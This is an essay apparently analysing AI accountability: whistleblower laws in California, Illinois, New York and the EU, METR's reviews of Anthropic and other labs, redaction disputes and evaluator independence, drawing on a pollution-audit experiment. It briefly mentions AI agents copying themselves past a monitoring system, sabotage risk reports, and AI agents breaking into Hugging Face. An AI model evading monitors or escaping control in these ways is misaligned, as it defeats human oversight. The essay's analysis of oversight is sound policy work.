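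In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would create a national system of licensed verification organisations. According to Freedman and Hadfield, these organisations would judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds. That is harder and more useful than checking whether the company followed its framework, since a company can follow a bad one. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, which the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists as the source of the California bill, so he has been promoting this model for some time. The FRONTIER Act does not appear to have become law.

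On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) noted the same day that its enforcement was unclear.

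The board committee could matter to in-house researchers because if an auditor hears of a finding that managers ignored, the directors will have it in writing. But a researcher will hesitate to tell the auditor if she could lose her job for it, and she couldn't rely on the accord in court because it is not a law.

### Who counts as a whistleblower

SB 53's whistleblower section protects only a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes most safety researchers at a frontier developer, but not an economist, a lawyer or an engineer who happens to see something alarming.

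A covered employee may report a problem if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. She may report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The company may not punish her for such a report or make her sign a contract that forbids it.

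Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, update them monthly on the investigation and share their reports with directors quarterly. OpenAI's written policy sets no timetable for safety concerns, so the law adds one for serious concerns. Luskin (2025) welcomed the secure channel and the requirement to remind staff of their rights.

The few employees the law covers have strong protections. If the company fires one of them, she can sue, and she has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by the tougher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge deciding whether to block the dismissal temporarily must consider whether the dismissal would deter other staff from using their rights.

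Contractors are not covered employees under SB 53, because legislators removed them from the bill. This omission is significant because the industry uses contractors to test its models. SB 53 doesn't mention former employees either. A company may not enforce a contract that stops a covered employee from making a protected report, but a court would have to decide whether someone who has left the company still counts as a covered employee.

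Other employees can rely on an older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects staff who tell a government agency or somebody with authority over them about what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. SB 53 expressly leaves this right in place, so an engineer who isn't a covered employee is still protected if she reports that the company has broken SB 53. She has less protection if she reports something dangerous but legal.

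The Illinois law copies much of California's whistleblower section and adds the state's emergency management agency to those who may receive a report. But it leaves out the rules on lawsuits and the burden of proof. It sets no fine for retaliation and gives individuals no right to sue over violations. A researcher who faced retaliation in Illinois would therefore have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law covers former employees and individual contractors. It protects reports of violations of law and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

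The EU's whistleblower directive is broader still. It covers contractors, former staff and job applicants who report breaches of listed EU laws, which now include the AI Act. It can sometimes also protect people who go public, as OpenAI tells its European staff in its policy. None of the three state AI laws protects a disclosure to a newspaper.

A bill in Congress would narrow the gap between Europe and America. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with colleagues from both parties in May 2025, would cover employees and contractors nationwide. As introduced, it would protect reports of federal offences involving AI, of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and of a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would set no minimum number of victims. Workers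 who faced retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court for reinstatement and double back pay. But the bill would still protect only reports made to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or people inside the company, not to reporters or private evaluators. It does not appear to have passed.

### An economist whose study the company shelves

Suppose an economist at an AI company in San Francisco finds that businesses using the company's model have cut their hiring of junior accountants by 12%. Her managers decide not to publish the finding.

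No law described here requires companies to disclose research on job losses. Job losses are not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, even if people lose billions of dollars in wages, because they don't come from a single incident involving a weapon, a crime by the model or a loss of control. The ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and the company's compliance with its framework, so a spokesperson wouldn't break SB 53 by falsely claiming that the model creates more jobs than it destroys. SB 53 doesn't protect an economist whose study the company shelves, because she isn't a covered employee. Section 1102.5 probably won't help her either, because shelving a study is legal.

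A researcher can argue her case inside the company, but she has no special protection if her boss retaliates. She can also consult a lawyer. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets her show confidential material to a lawyer or an official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so it does not cover concerns about lawful conduct.

If an AI company told investors that its own research found no effect on hiring, a researcher whose study did find one could take it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as Frances Haugen did with Facebook's documents. Misleading investors is illegal even for a private company, and federal law would protect her from retaliation for the report. But her complaint would have to be about misleading investors, and the SEC has no duty to publish her research.

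Otherwise, her best option may be to leave and repeat the work elsewhere. California generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so she could move to a university or another company at once. She would have to leave the data behind and keep the unpublished result secret.

A law that Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 may give her some replacement data. Employers in California will have to disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). These disclosures would not capture her finding, though, because a firm can hire fewer junior accountants without laying anybody off.

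An economist in Paris would have a slightly better argument, because systemic risk under the AI Act can include harm to society as a whole. She would still need reasonable grounds to think her employer had broken the Act, for instance by ignoring a risk it had a duty to assess. Disagreeing with the decision not to publish would not be enough.

### A safety researcher who tells an evaluator

Suppose a safety researcher at the same company discovers that the system for monitoring its AI agents misses a third of their attempts to copy themselves to outside computers. If she is a covered employee and believes this could lead to a catastrophe, her protection under SB 53 depends on whom she tells.

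| Whom she tells | Does SB 53's whistleblower section cover it? |
|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes |
| A covered colleague with power to investigate | Yes |
| California's attorney general | Yes |
| A federal authority | Yes |
| METR or another private evaluator | No |
| The UK's AI Security Institute | No |
| A newspaper | No |

She could lose her job for sending METR the same email that she sent the attorney general. If the company had authorised her to talk to METR, she wouldn't be breaking her confidentiality agreement, but that might not protect her job, because American employers can generally fire people for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Tomek Korbak, whose contact with METR was part of his job at OpenAI, says the company fired him over how he handled that contact.

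She would be safer if she first reported the flaw in writing to her manager or the attorney general. If the company then fired her, it would have to prove that it would have done so without the report. It could point to her email to METR as an independent reason, and a court might agree. Reporting first would still help her, because a dismissal two days after a protected report looks suspicious.

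She should also read the company's published framework. If the company promises there to investigate any failure of its monitoring within a week, and it hasn't done so, she can report a violation of SB 53. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke its promise, and doesn't have to argue that the flaw could kill 50 people. Staff can therefore safely report more when a company's promises are specific.

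Even the compulsory audits in Illinois do not close this gap. The auditor is entitled to the necessary documents, but auditors are not among the people to whom a covered employee may make a protected report. If a researcher in Chicago frankly answered an auditor's question about whether the monitoring worked, the law's whistleblower section would not clearly protect her. Legislators could fix this by adding auditors to the list. This would be worth doing before the first audits in 2028, because auditors will miss a lot if employees who fear retaliation stay silent.

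### Do the laws just produce paperwork?

Critics of disclosure rules worry that companies will produce reports full of standard phrases that nobody reads. *AI Audits* favours outside audits but lists box-ticking among their risks. SB 53 may even encourage vagueness. A company could satisfy the duty to describe its approach by promising four weeks of outside testing before every launch, or by promising to use outside testers "where appropriate". The second promise is almost impossible to break, so a company that makes it is less likely to pay a fine.

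New York's version requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, and the state can write further rules. That should help if the regulator is willing to reject vague documents. The auditors in Illinois can also point out when a company has followed its framework only because the framework requires so little. *AI Audits* suggests letting regulators demand an outside evaluation after particular events, such as a safety incident or a major increase in a model's abilities. A company could not easily meet that demand by reusing last year's text.

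Even dull reports have some value. If a company publicly states that it tests for a danger, an employee who knows that it doesn't has something illegal to report. Before SB 53, she could only have accused the company of hypocrisy, so the statement would have been much less useful to her.

Companies also complain about having to follow different rules in different states. Xinhua reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's auditing bills partly because they could add to these differences. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic backed SB 53 while still arguing for federal standards, and that OpenAI had not endorsed the bill.

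The state laws differ, but so far they mostly don't conflict. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline. All three states can let companies follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead, and SB 813 tells California's agency to accept audits prepared for similar requirements where practicable. Filing similar documents in three states costs money, but companies with more than $500 million in revenue can afford it.

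The complaint about duplicated rules will become stronger if 20 more states pass their own versions of SB 53. Newsom and OpenAI have both called for national rules, which could spare companies the duplication and protect researchers in states that have no such law. But if a federal law overrides SB 53 and has no whistleblower section of its own, safety researchers in California could end up with less protection than they have now. In 2025, some members of Congress tried to block state AI laws for ten years without first agreeing on a national replacement, but they failed.

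## What can outside reviewers see, and what may they publish?

No American AI law yet requires frontier developers to show their internal records to outside reviewers, and the compulsory audits in Illinois don't start until 2028. Until then, reviewers can see and publish only what they negotiate with the companies. METR has described its agreements in some detail, so its reviews between October 2025 and November 2026 are a good guide to what companies will allow.

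Two contract terms affect what an outside evaluator can publish. Editorial independence lets the evaluator publish its conclusions without the company's approval, and a redaction right lets the company remove material from the evaluator's public report. An agreement can contain both, in which case the public may get an honest conclusion without the evidence behind it.

METR explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. In METR's early reviews, Anthropic wrote the case that its models were safe and METR commented on it. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what the public version left out. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared an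 unredacted version of its report and other materials in March.

### A sound conclusion on weak evidence

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. On 8 May, METR published its view that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

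Part of Anthropic's evidence was an internal survey about how staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and Anthropic's framing of the questions. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. Even a unanimous answer from a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a company asks 15 employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher and all 15 say no, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 18% of its whole staff would say yes.

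Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". One answer hardly changes the total, but an employee may leave a question blank to avoid giving bad news.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic's argument focused on whether AI could fully automate research, even though AI could speed research up a great deal before then, which could also be dangerous.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report. By May it also had its own test results, and nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating an important field. METR was right to judge the conclusion separately from the company's evidence, because a company that reaches the right answer on weak evidence can easily keep using that evidence after the answer has changed.

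METR published two versions of this review. It wrote the second to match corrections that it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and it still found the evidence inadequate. It explained the differences in an appendix and advised readers to use the original, which covers the report as METR first received it. If METR had published only the second version, readers would not have known what Anthropic had first put forward.

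METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey, internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster research. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out, so nobody outside the company had checked that decision.

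The review came about three months after the report. Since Anthropic promises a new risk report every three to six months, a review that slow may appear when the next report is almost due.

### Four companies that could leave quietly

METR also took on the more ambitious task of writing its own report instead of assessing a company's. Between February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report that appeared in May.

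The four companies had no right to approve that report. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for review and approval. This time it sent the companies a draft one week before publication, for information only, and made small changes in response to their comments.

However, a company could withdraw without any announcement until it approved the release of its information, so it could leave after reading METR's private report and disliking it. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, the public would have read a reassuring report about the other four. There is no sign that this happened, but the agreement would have kept it hidden if it had.

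METR presumably offered this exit because companies might otherwise have refused to take part. That was a reasonable concession for a first attempt, but it would be much less reasonable in a permanent system, because the public most needs to hear about the companies with something to hide.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that several interesting supporting details had been removed without a note. METR's assurance that the companies redacted nothing else important therefore applies only to what mattered for those conclusions, and readers can't rely on it much for other questions, such as how each company treats its safety staff.

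METR also admitted that it had sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

Leaving out a shaky, irrelevant claim is good editing. But if METR was less strict with shaky claims that made a company look good, its report could favour the company even if every sentence in it was true. METR did not say whether it applied the same standard to flattering and unflattering claims. Readers lose more when a report avoids comparisons, which are what customers would most like to see. They are also what companies would most like to avoid, as the allegation that DeepMind blocked an unfavourable paper on Gemini suggests.

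METR disclosed all these weaknesses itself and said it hadn't designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. One reader replied to its announcement that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That was probably true in May. A few months later, after AI agents had broken into Hugging Face and more than 1,000 employees had called for slower development, the companies needed an outsider to vouch for them more than they had before.

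### Promises of independence

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to adopt embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the proposal. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the idea immediately, regardless of what its competitors did.

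He also said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Sam Altman promised them more access the same month.

Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it at any time. This is the main weakness in Amodei's comparison to bank supervision, since a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors.

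On 13 October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They also said both companies still wanted strict control until at least 5 October, weeks after their promises (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

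Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its work with evaluators. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide on their own methods and findings and on what to publish. A new firm, however, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes anything, until it knows the company's models better. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. It said that it normally cuts confidential details and that evaluators are free to disclose any large cuts.

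Neither company denied wanting some control, so the sources were probably broadly right. Anthropic's explanation is understandable, because an inexperienced firm could give away a secret by accident. But Amodei's promise, as Reuters quoted it, had no exception for new firms. The exception also lets Anthropic replace an evaluator that had earned its independence with a newcomer whose reports it could reject. It would help if the exception ended at a fixed point, such as after six months or the firm's second report.

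OpenAI's arrangement depends on what counts as a large cut. Deleting a single failure rate could reverse a reader's opinion, even though deleting ten pages of background might not matter to anyone. An evaluator should be free to say that a cut matters, however short it is.

Some contracts may give reviewers more freedom to publish. Stan mentions one that Reuters has seen. It states that the companies already using it let review firms publish confidential details without the companies' consent. Stan does not name those companies.

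The people who spoke to Reuters also described two precautions under discussion. One would have company employees watch embedded evaluators as they work, which could easily discourage the staff whom evaluators most need to hear from from speaking openly. A researcher with a doubtful result that her manager has dismissed will probably not raise it in front of a colleague who reports to that manager, especially after OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak over his communication with METR. A company could protect its secrets with less harm by recording which files the evaluators open and keeping their interviews private.

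The other precaution would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would make leaks less likely, but it would also keep any one person from comparing two companies' practices while both were fresh in mind. Few people have the skills for this work, so requiring a separate team for each company could leave some companies without one.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access. METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

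Anthropic gave up control over what METR concludes but kept some control over the evidence METR may show. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stressed that the company could not veto METR's conclusions, while *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) stressed that it could require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

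METR's staff can't easily disclose elsewhere what has been redacted from a report. METR's February 2026 account of its confidentiality rules said that staff should comment on AI companies only on the basis of public information, and should avoid sweeping statements about them outside official publications. Staff working on an unreleased model refer to it and its developer by a codename, such as "playful-panda". METR would struggle to get access without rules like these, but they leave an evaluator in much the same position as an employee with a confidentiality agreement, so the public will learn only what the official report includes.

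### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most revealing test of these terms came on 5 November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because if each model helps build a better one, a company's models could improve faster than anyone can assess their dangers.

The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, so it began before Amodei's promise. METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal figures on test scores, training, staffing and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could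 decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic for their test scores.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have results that someone can grade. The team drew partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.

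| Basis for the estimate | Speed relative to March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Benchmark scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark scores, other ways of analysing them | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark scores, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

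A figure of 1.9 means that Anthropic's models gained as many points in one year as they would have in almost two years at the old rate. The confidence interval allows for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include, so it makes the estimate look more certain than it is. The figures in the table range from one that would hardly matter to one that would be alarming, and METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well.

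METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

Access to unreleased models clearly improved the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that someone who sees only public models could attribute the change to a single jump with one new model. The internal models make that explanation much harder to believe. They also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

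Being inside also helped METR judge how much weight to give employees' own impressions. In informal emoji polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher may write code in an hour instead of a day and still wait two weeks for a training run, so a 12-fold speedup in individual work doesn't make the company's models improve 12 times faster.

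Anthropic did not change METR's highest-level conclusions, but it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing items.

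METR found nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which Lorica (2026) considers significant in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Readers cannot check this finding against the analysis of which stages of research slow Anthropic down, and by how much, because the company redacted it. The same problem affects METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR called that figure highly uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure. The benchmark estimates are easier to assess, so outsiders can be fairly confident that scores are rising faster, but much less confident about why or how long that will continue.

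Anthropic's redactions removed much of the support for METR's unwelcome conclusion but left the conclusion itself alone. In 2020, by contrast, Google's publication reviewers changed the tone of papers and left most of the findings in place. Anthropic's redactions were better for the public than Google's changes, provided METR's judgement is good.

Partway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so there is no reason to think the company was hiding a bad result. But allocating computing power is one of the less visible ways managers can control safety research, and the check could have shown whether the safety teams were getting much of it. The public knows about the cancelled check only because METR disclosed it. Under the terms of the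 spring pilot, a company could have withdrawn entirely without even that much becoming public.

METR noted that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. It criticised them anyway, writing that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On the same day, METR published a second document that let the public compare Anthropic's private and public statements. In its public August risk report, Anthropic had acknowledged a large speed-up in its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

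METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement clearly softened the private estimate. It was literally consistent with the estimate, since 1.97 is less than two, but most readers would picture something like 1.5. If an estimate of 1.97 has a typical error of 0.3 in either direction, there is a 46% chance that the true figure was above two. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would reduce that chance, though evidently not enough for the company to rule out a figure above two.

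Anthropic gave the public some warning. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that the company had lowered its confidence that the speed-up was below twofold, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. A careful reader could have inferred that the claim was uncertain, but not that the central estimate was almost exactly twofold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought these models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not describe herself as one of its investigators, read METR's longer assessment of Anthropic and wrote that the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

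The researchers had apparently been frank in the private version, which at least 200 employees could read in full. Any of them could have noticed that the public version sounded more reassuring, but their duty of confidentiality would have discouraged them from telling anyone. The difference became known about twelve weeks later, when an outsider with access to both versions pointed it out.

Publishing the comparison also required Anthropic's consent. The company had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's review, and this comparison was embarrassing. Letting METR publish it is better evidence of good faith than letting METR report that research had sped up, since fast progress can impress investors. The public still depends on the company's goodwill, because the next comparison might be more embarrassing.

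### When the secret is the evidence

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is also a safety argument, because someone who fears an AI race shouldn't want every developer to learn the quickest way to automate its research.

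For many risks, a company can publish the evidence and still protect its methods. An outsider checking whether a model's filters block requests about biological weapons needs the failure rate and a description of the test, but not the details of how the company trained the model. A competitor gains almost nothing from learning, for example, that the filters missed 3% of attempts.

Evidence that research is accelerating is much harder to separate from valuable secrets. If METR had written, "Engineers used to spend three weeks preparing each experiment, and AI now does it in a day, so the main delay is checking the results," the public would have learned that research could speed up again as soon as AI got better at checking, and a competitor would have learned what to automate first. One of Reuters' sources, who was familiar with past dealings with the companies, said that this kind of overlap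 between secrets and evidence of risk leads to arguments and redactions.

A useful test for whether a company can keep something secret is whether knowing it would change a reasonable reader's opinion of the risk. If it would, the company should have to publish a substitute, such as a range instead of an exact figure, or the share of research time spent on a bottleneck without naming the bottleneck. A range would work well for the division of computing power between safety and capabilities. If a company said that between 5% and 10% goes to safety, competitors would learn little about how to build a model, but the public would learn a lot about the company's priorities.

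Under METR's agreement for the November assessment, Anthropic alone decided what to redact, so it judged whether its own secrets were important enough to hide from people assessing its risks. METR recorded Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them. An independent expert bound by a confidentiality agreement could settle disputes over redactions if the company explained how a competitor could use each passage it wanted to redact.

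Even the stated reason for a redaction gives readers a weak hint about what was removed. If details of Anthropic's research could help other companies accelerate, some of those details probably describe methods that work well. But they could also describe failed experiments, since knowing what failed would save a competitor time too.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (September 2026) argued that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers have to trust their honesty but not their judgement on hard scientific questions. Cotra thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, so finding and sharing evidence matters more for now than certifying that a company is safe. Published evidence would also show which evaluators do good work, since readers who see only verdicts may not be able to tell a careful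 evaluator from a lenient one.

Cotra points out that competitors mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. Secrecy can therefore slow the spread of safety work as well as of techniques for faster research. This weakens the case for broad redactions, though it doesn't justify publishing instructions for speeding up AI development.

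METR's August report on OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in came closer to Cotra's ideal. METR didn't share its prompts or code, but Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as Cotra could. Investigators can explain a break-in largely by describing what the agents did, whereas explaining why research is speeding up has to touch on how the company builds its models, so it would be unfair to conclude that OpenAI is more open than Anthropic.

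Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for getting the report. He also endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the redacted material. Lawmakers could then judge the evidence without showing it to competitors, although they would need technical staff to understand it.

Giving the redacted evidence to a second evaluator would be quicker. Suppose each evaluator has an 80% chance of correctly judging whether the acceleration will continue, and both answers seem equally likely beforehand. If the evaluators work independently and agree, their chance of being right rises to 94%. The gain would be smaller in practice, because a company that chose misleading records for the first evaluator would probably show the second the same ones.

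Redactions could also expire after a year or so, like a security exemption from a publication rule. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, a year-old secret is now about as dated as a two-year-old one used to be. The redacted evidence would still come out too late to influence that year's decisions, so it would mainly help outsiders learn whether they had been right to trust METR's judgement.

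## Who chooses, pays and checks the reviewers?

Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers of METR's November assessment had to rely on METR's judgement, so it matters what METR could lose by upsetting the company. Outside evaluators don't report to anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI, but they can see confidential material only if the company invites them, and some also need the fees it pays.

### Depending on a company without working for it

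An outside evaluator that annoys a company's executives may lose its access to the company's models, much as an in-house researcher may lose her job. A group that exists to study unreleased models can't do much without that access. The company can let an agreement lapse, so it doesn't need to threaten anyone. This dependence on access helps explain why METR held back some weak claims that companies would have disliked.

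A company that chooses its own evaluator can also get a favourable review without influencing anyone. If five honest evaluators each had an independent 40% chance of judging a borderline model safe enough, one picked at random would approve it 40% of the time. A company that could approach all five in turn and publish only an approval would get one 92% of the time. Companies can't usually shop around this openly, but they often know which evaluators are strict, and METR's spring pilot would have let companies withdraw quietly.

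Fees add to the pressure on reviewers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

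The best evidence on how to fix this comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat by the same economists, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Since 1996 the state had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and sent a report to the state regulator.

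Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules for auditors looked strict. Audit teams needed recertification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. People in the business said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Taking the measurements properly cost more than that at most plants, so some auditors were probably not taking them all.

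The experiment included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The economists randomly assigned half of them to a reformed system and left the rest as they were.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Random assignment |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had agreed with the auditor | A central pool paid a flat fee, enough to cover the work and a modest profit |
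| Rechecks | None that affected the auditor | An independent agency repeated a random 20% of readings, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors in the second year |

Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Auditors in the reformed system were 23 percentage points, or about 80%, less likely to file such a false report.

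The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants improved most. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants in the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This weakens the argument that an AI evaluator can be trusted because its staff have integrity, since the same auditors behaved differently when someone else chose, paid and checked them.

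The economists tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They have some evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year, but it is weaker because it doesn't come from the random assignment itself. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

### What would work for AI

Random rechecks should work well for plain facts. If an evaluator reports that a model's filters missed 3% of requests for help with biological weapons, a second team can repeat the test. Even a low rate of checking strongly deters someone who cheats regularly. If each result has a 20% chance of being rechecked, there is a 67% chance that an evaluator who falsifies five results will have at least one of them rechecked.

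They would work much less well for judgements. Two agencies that measure the same chimney a week apart should get similar readings, but good evaluators can honestly disagree about whether AI will soon automate research. Paying evaluators for agreeing with a second opinion would bring back the problem of yes men, so a sensible scheme would recheck only the measurements.

Choosing evaluators at random would be harder with so few qualified groups, but even a draw among three would stop a company from picking the most lenient one. Paying evaluators from a central fund should be easier. Each frontier developer could contribute in proportion to its revenue, and the fund's managers would hire the evaluators.

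The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity, so an honest report could shut a polluter down. An AI company that receives a bad review today may suffer only embarrassment. There is also less room for improvement, because nobody has shown that AI evaluators file false reports at anything like the rate of the Gujarat auditors. METR has published several conclusions that Anthropic probably didn't welcome.

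### Donations, credits and fees

METR gets most of its funding from foundations and individual donors. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. But it uses large amounts of free tokens, which are credits for running the companies' models. Free tokens are easier to justify than cash because staff can't use them for personal expenses. Still, METR would need to raise more money if it had to buy them, so a company has something it could withdraw.

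Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, has looser rules. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The policy allows paid evaluations if Transluce discloses them, but Transluce had not done any when it last updated the policy.

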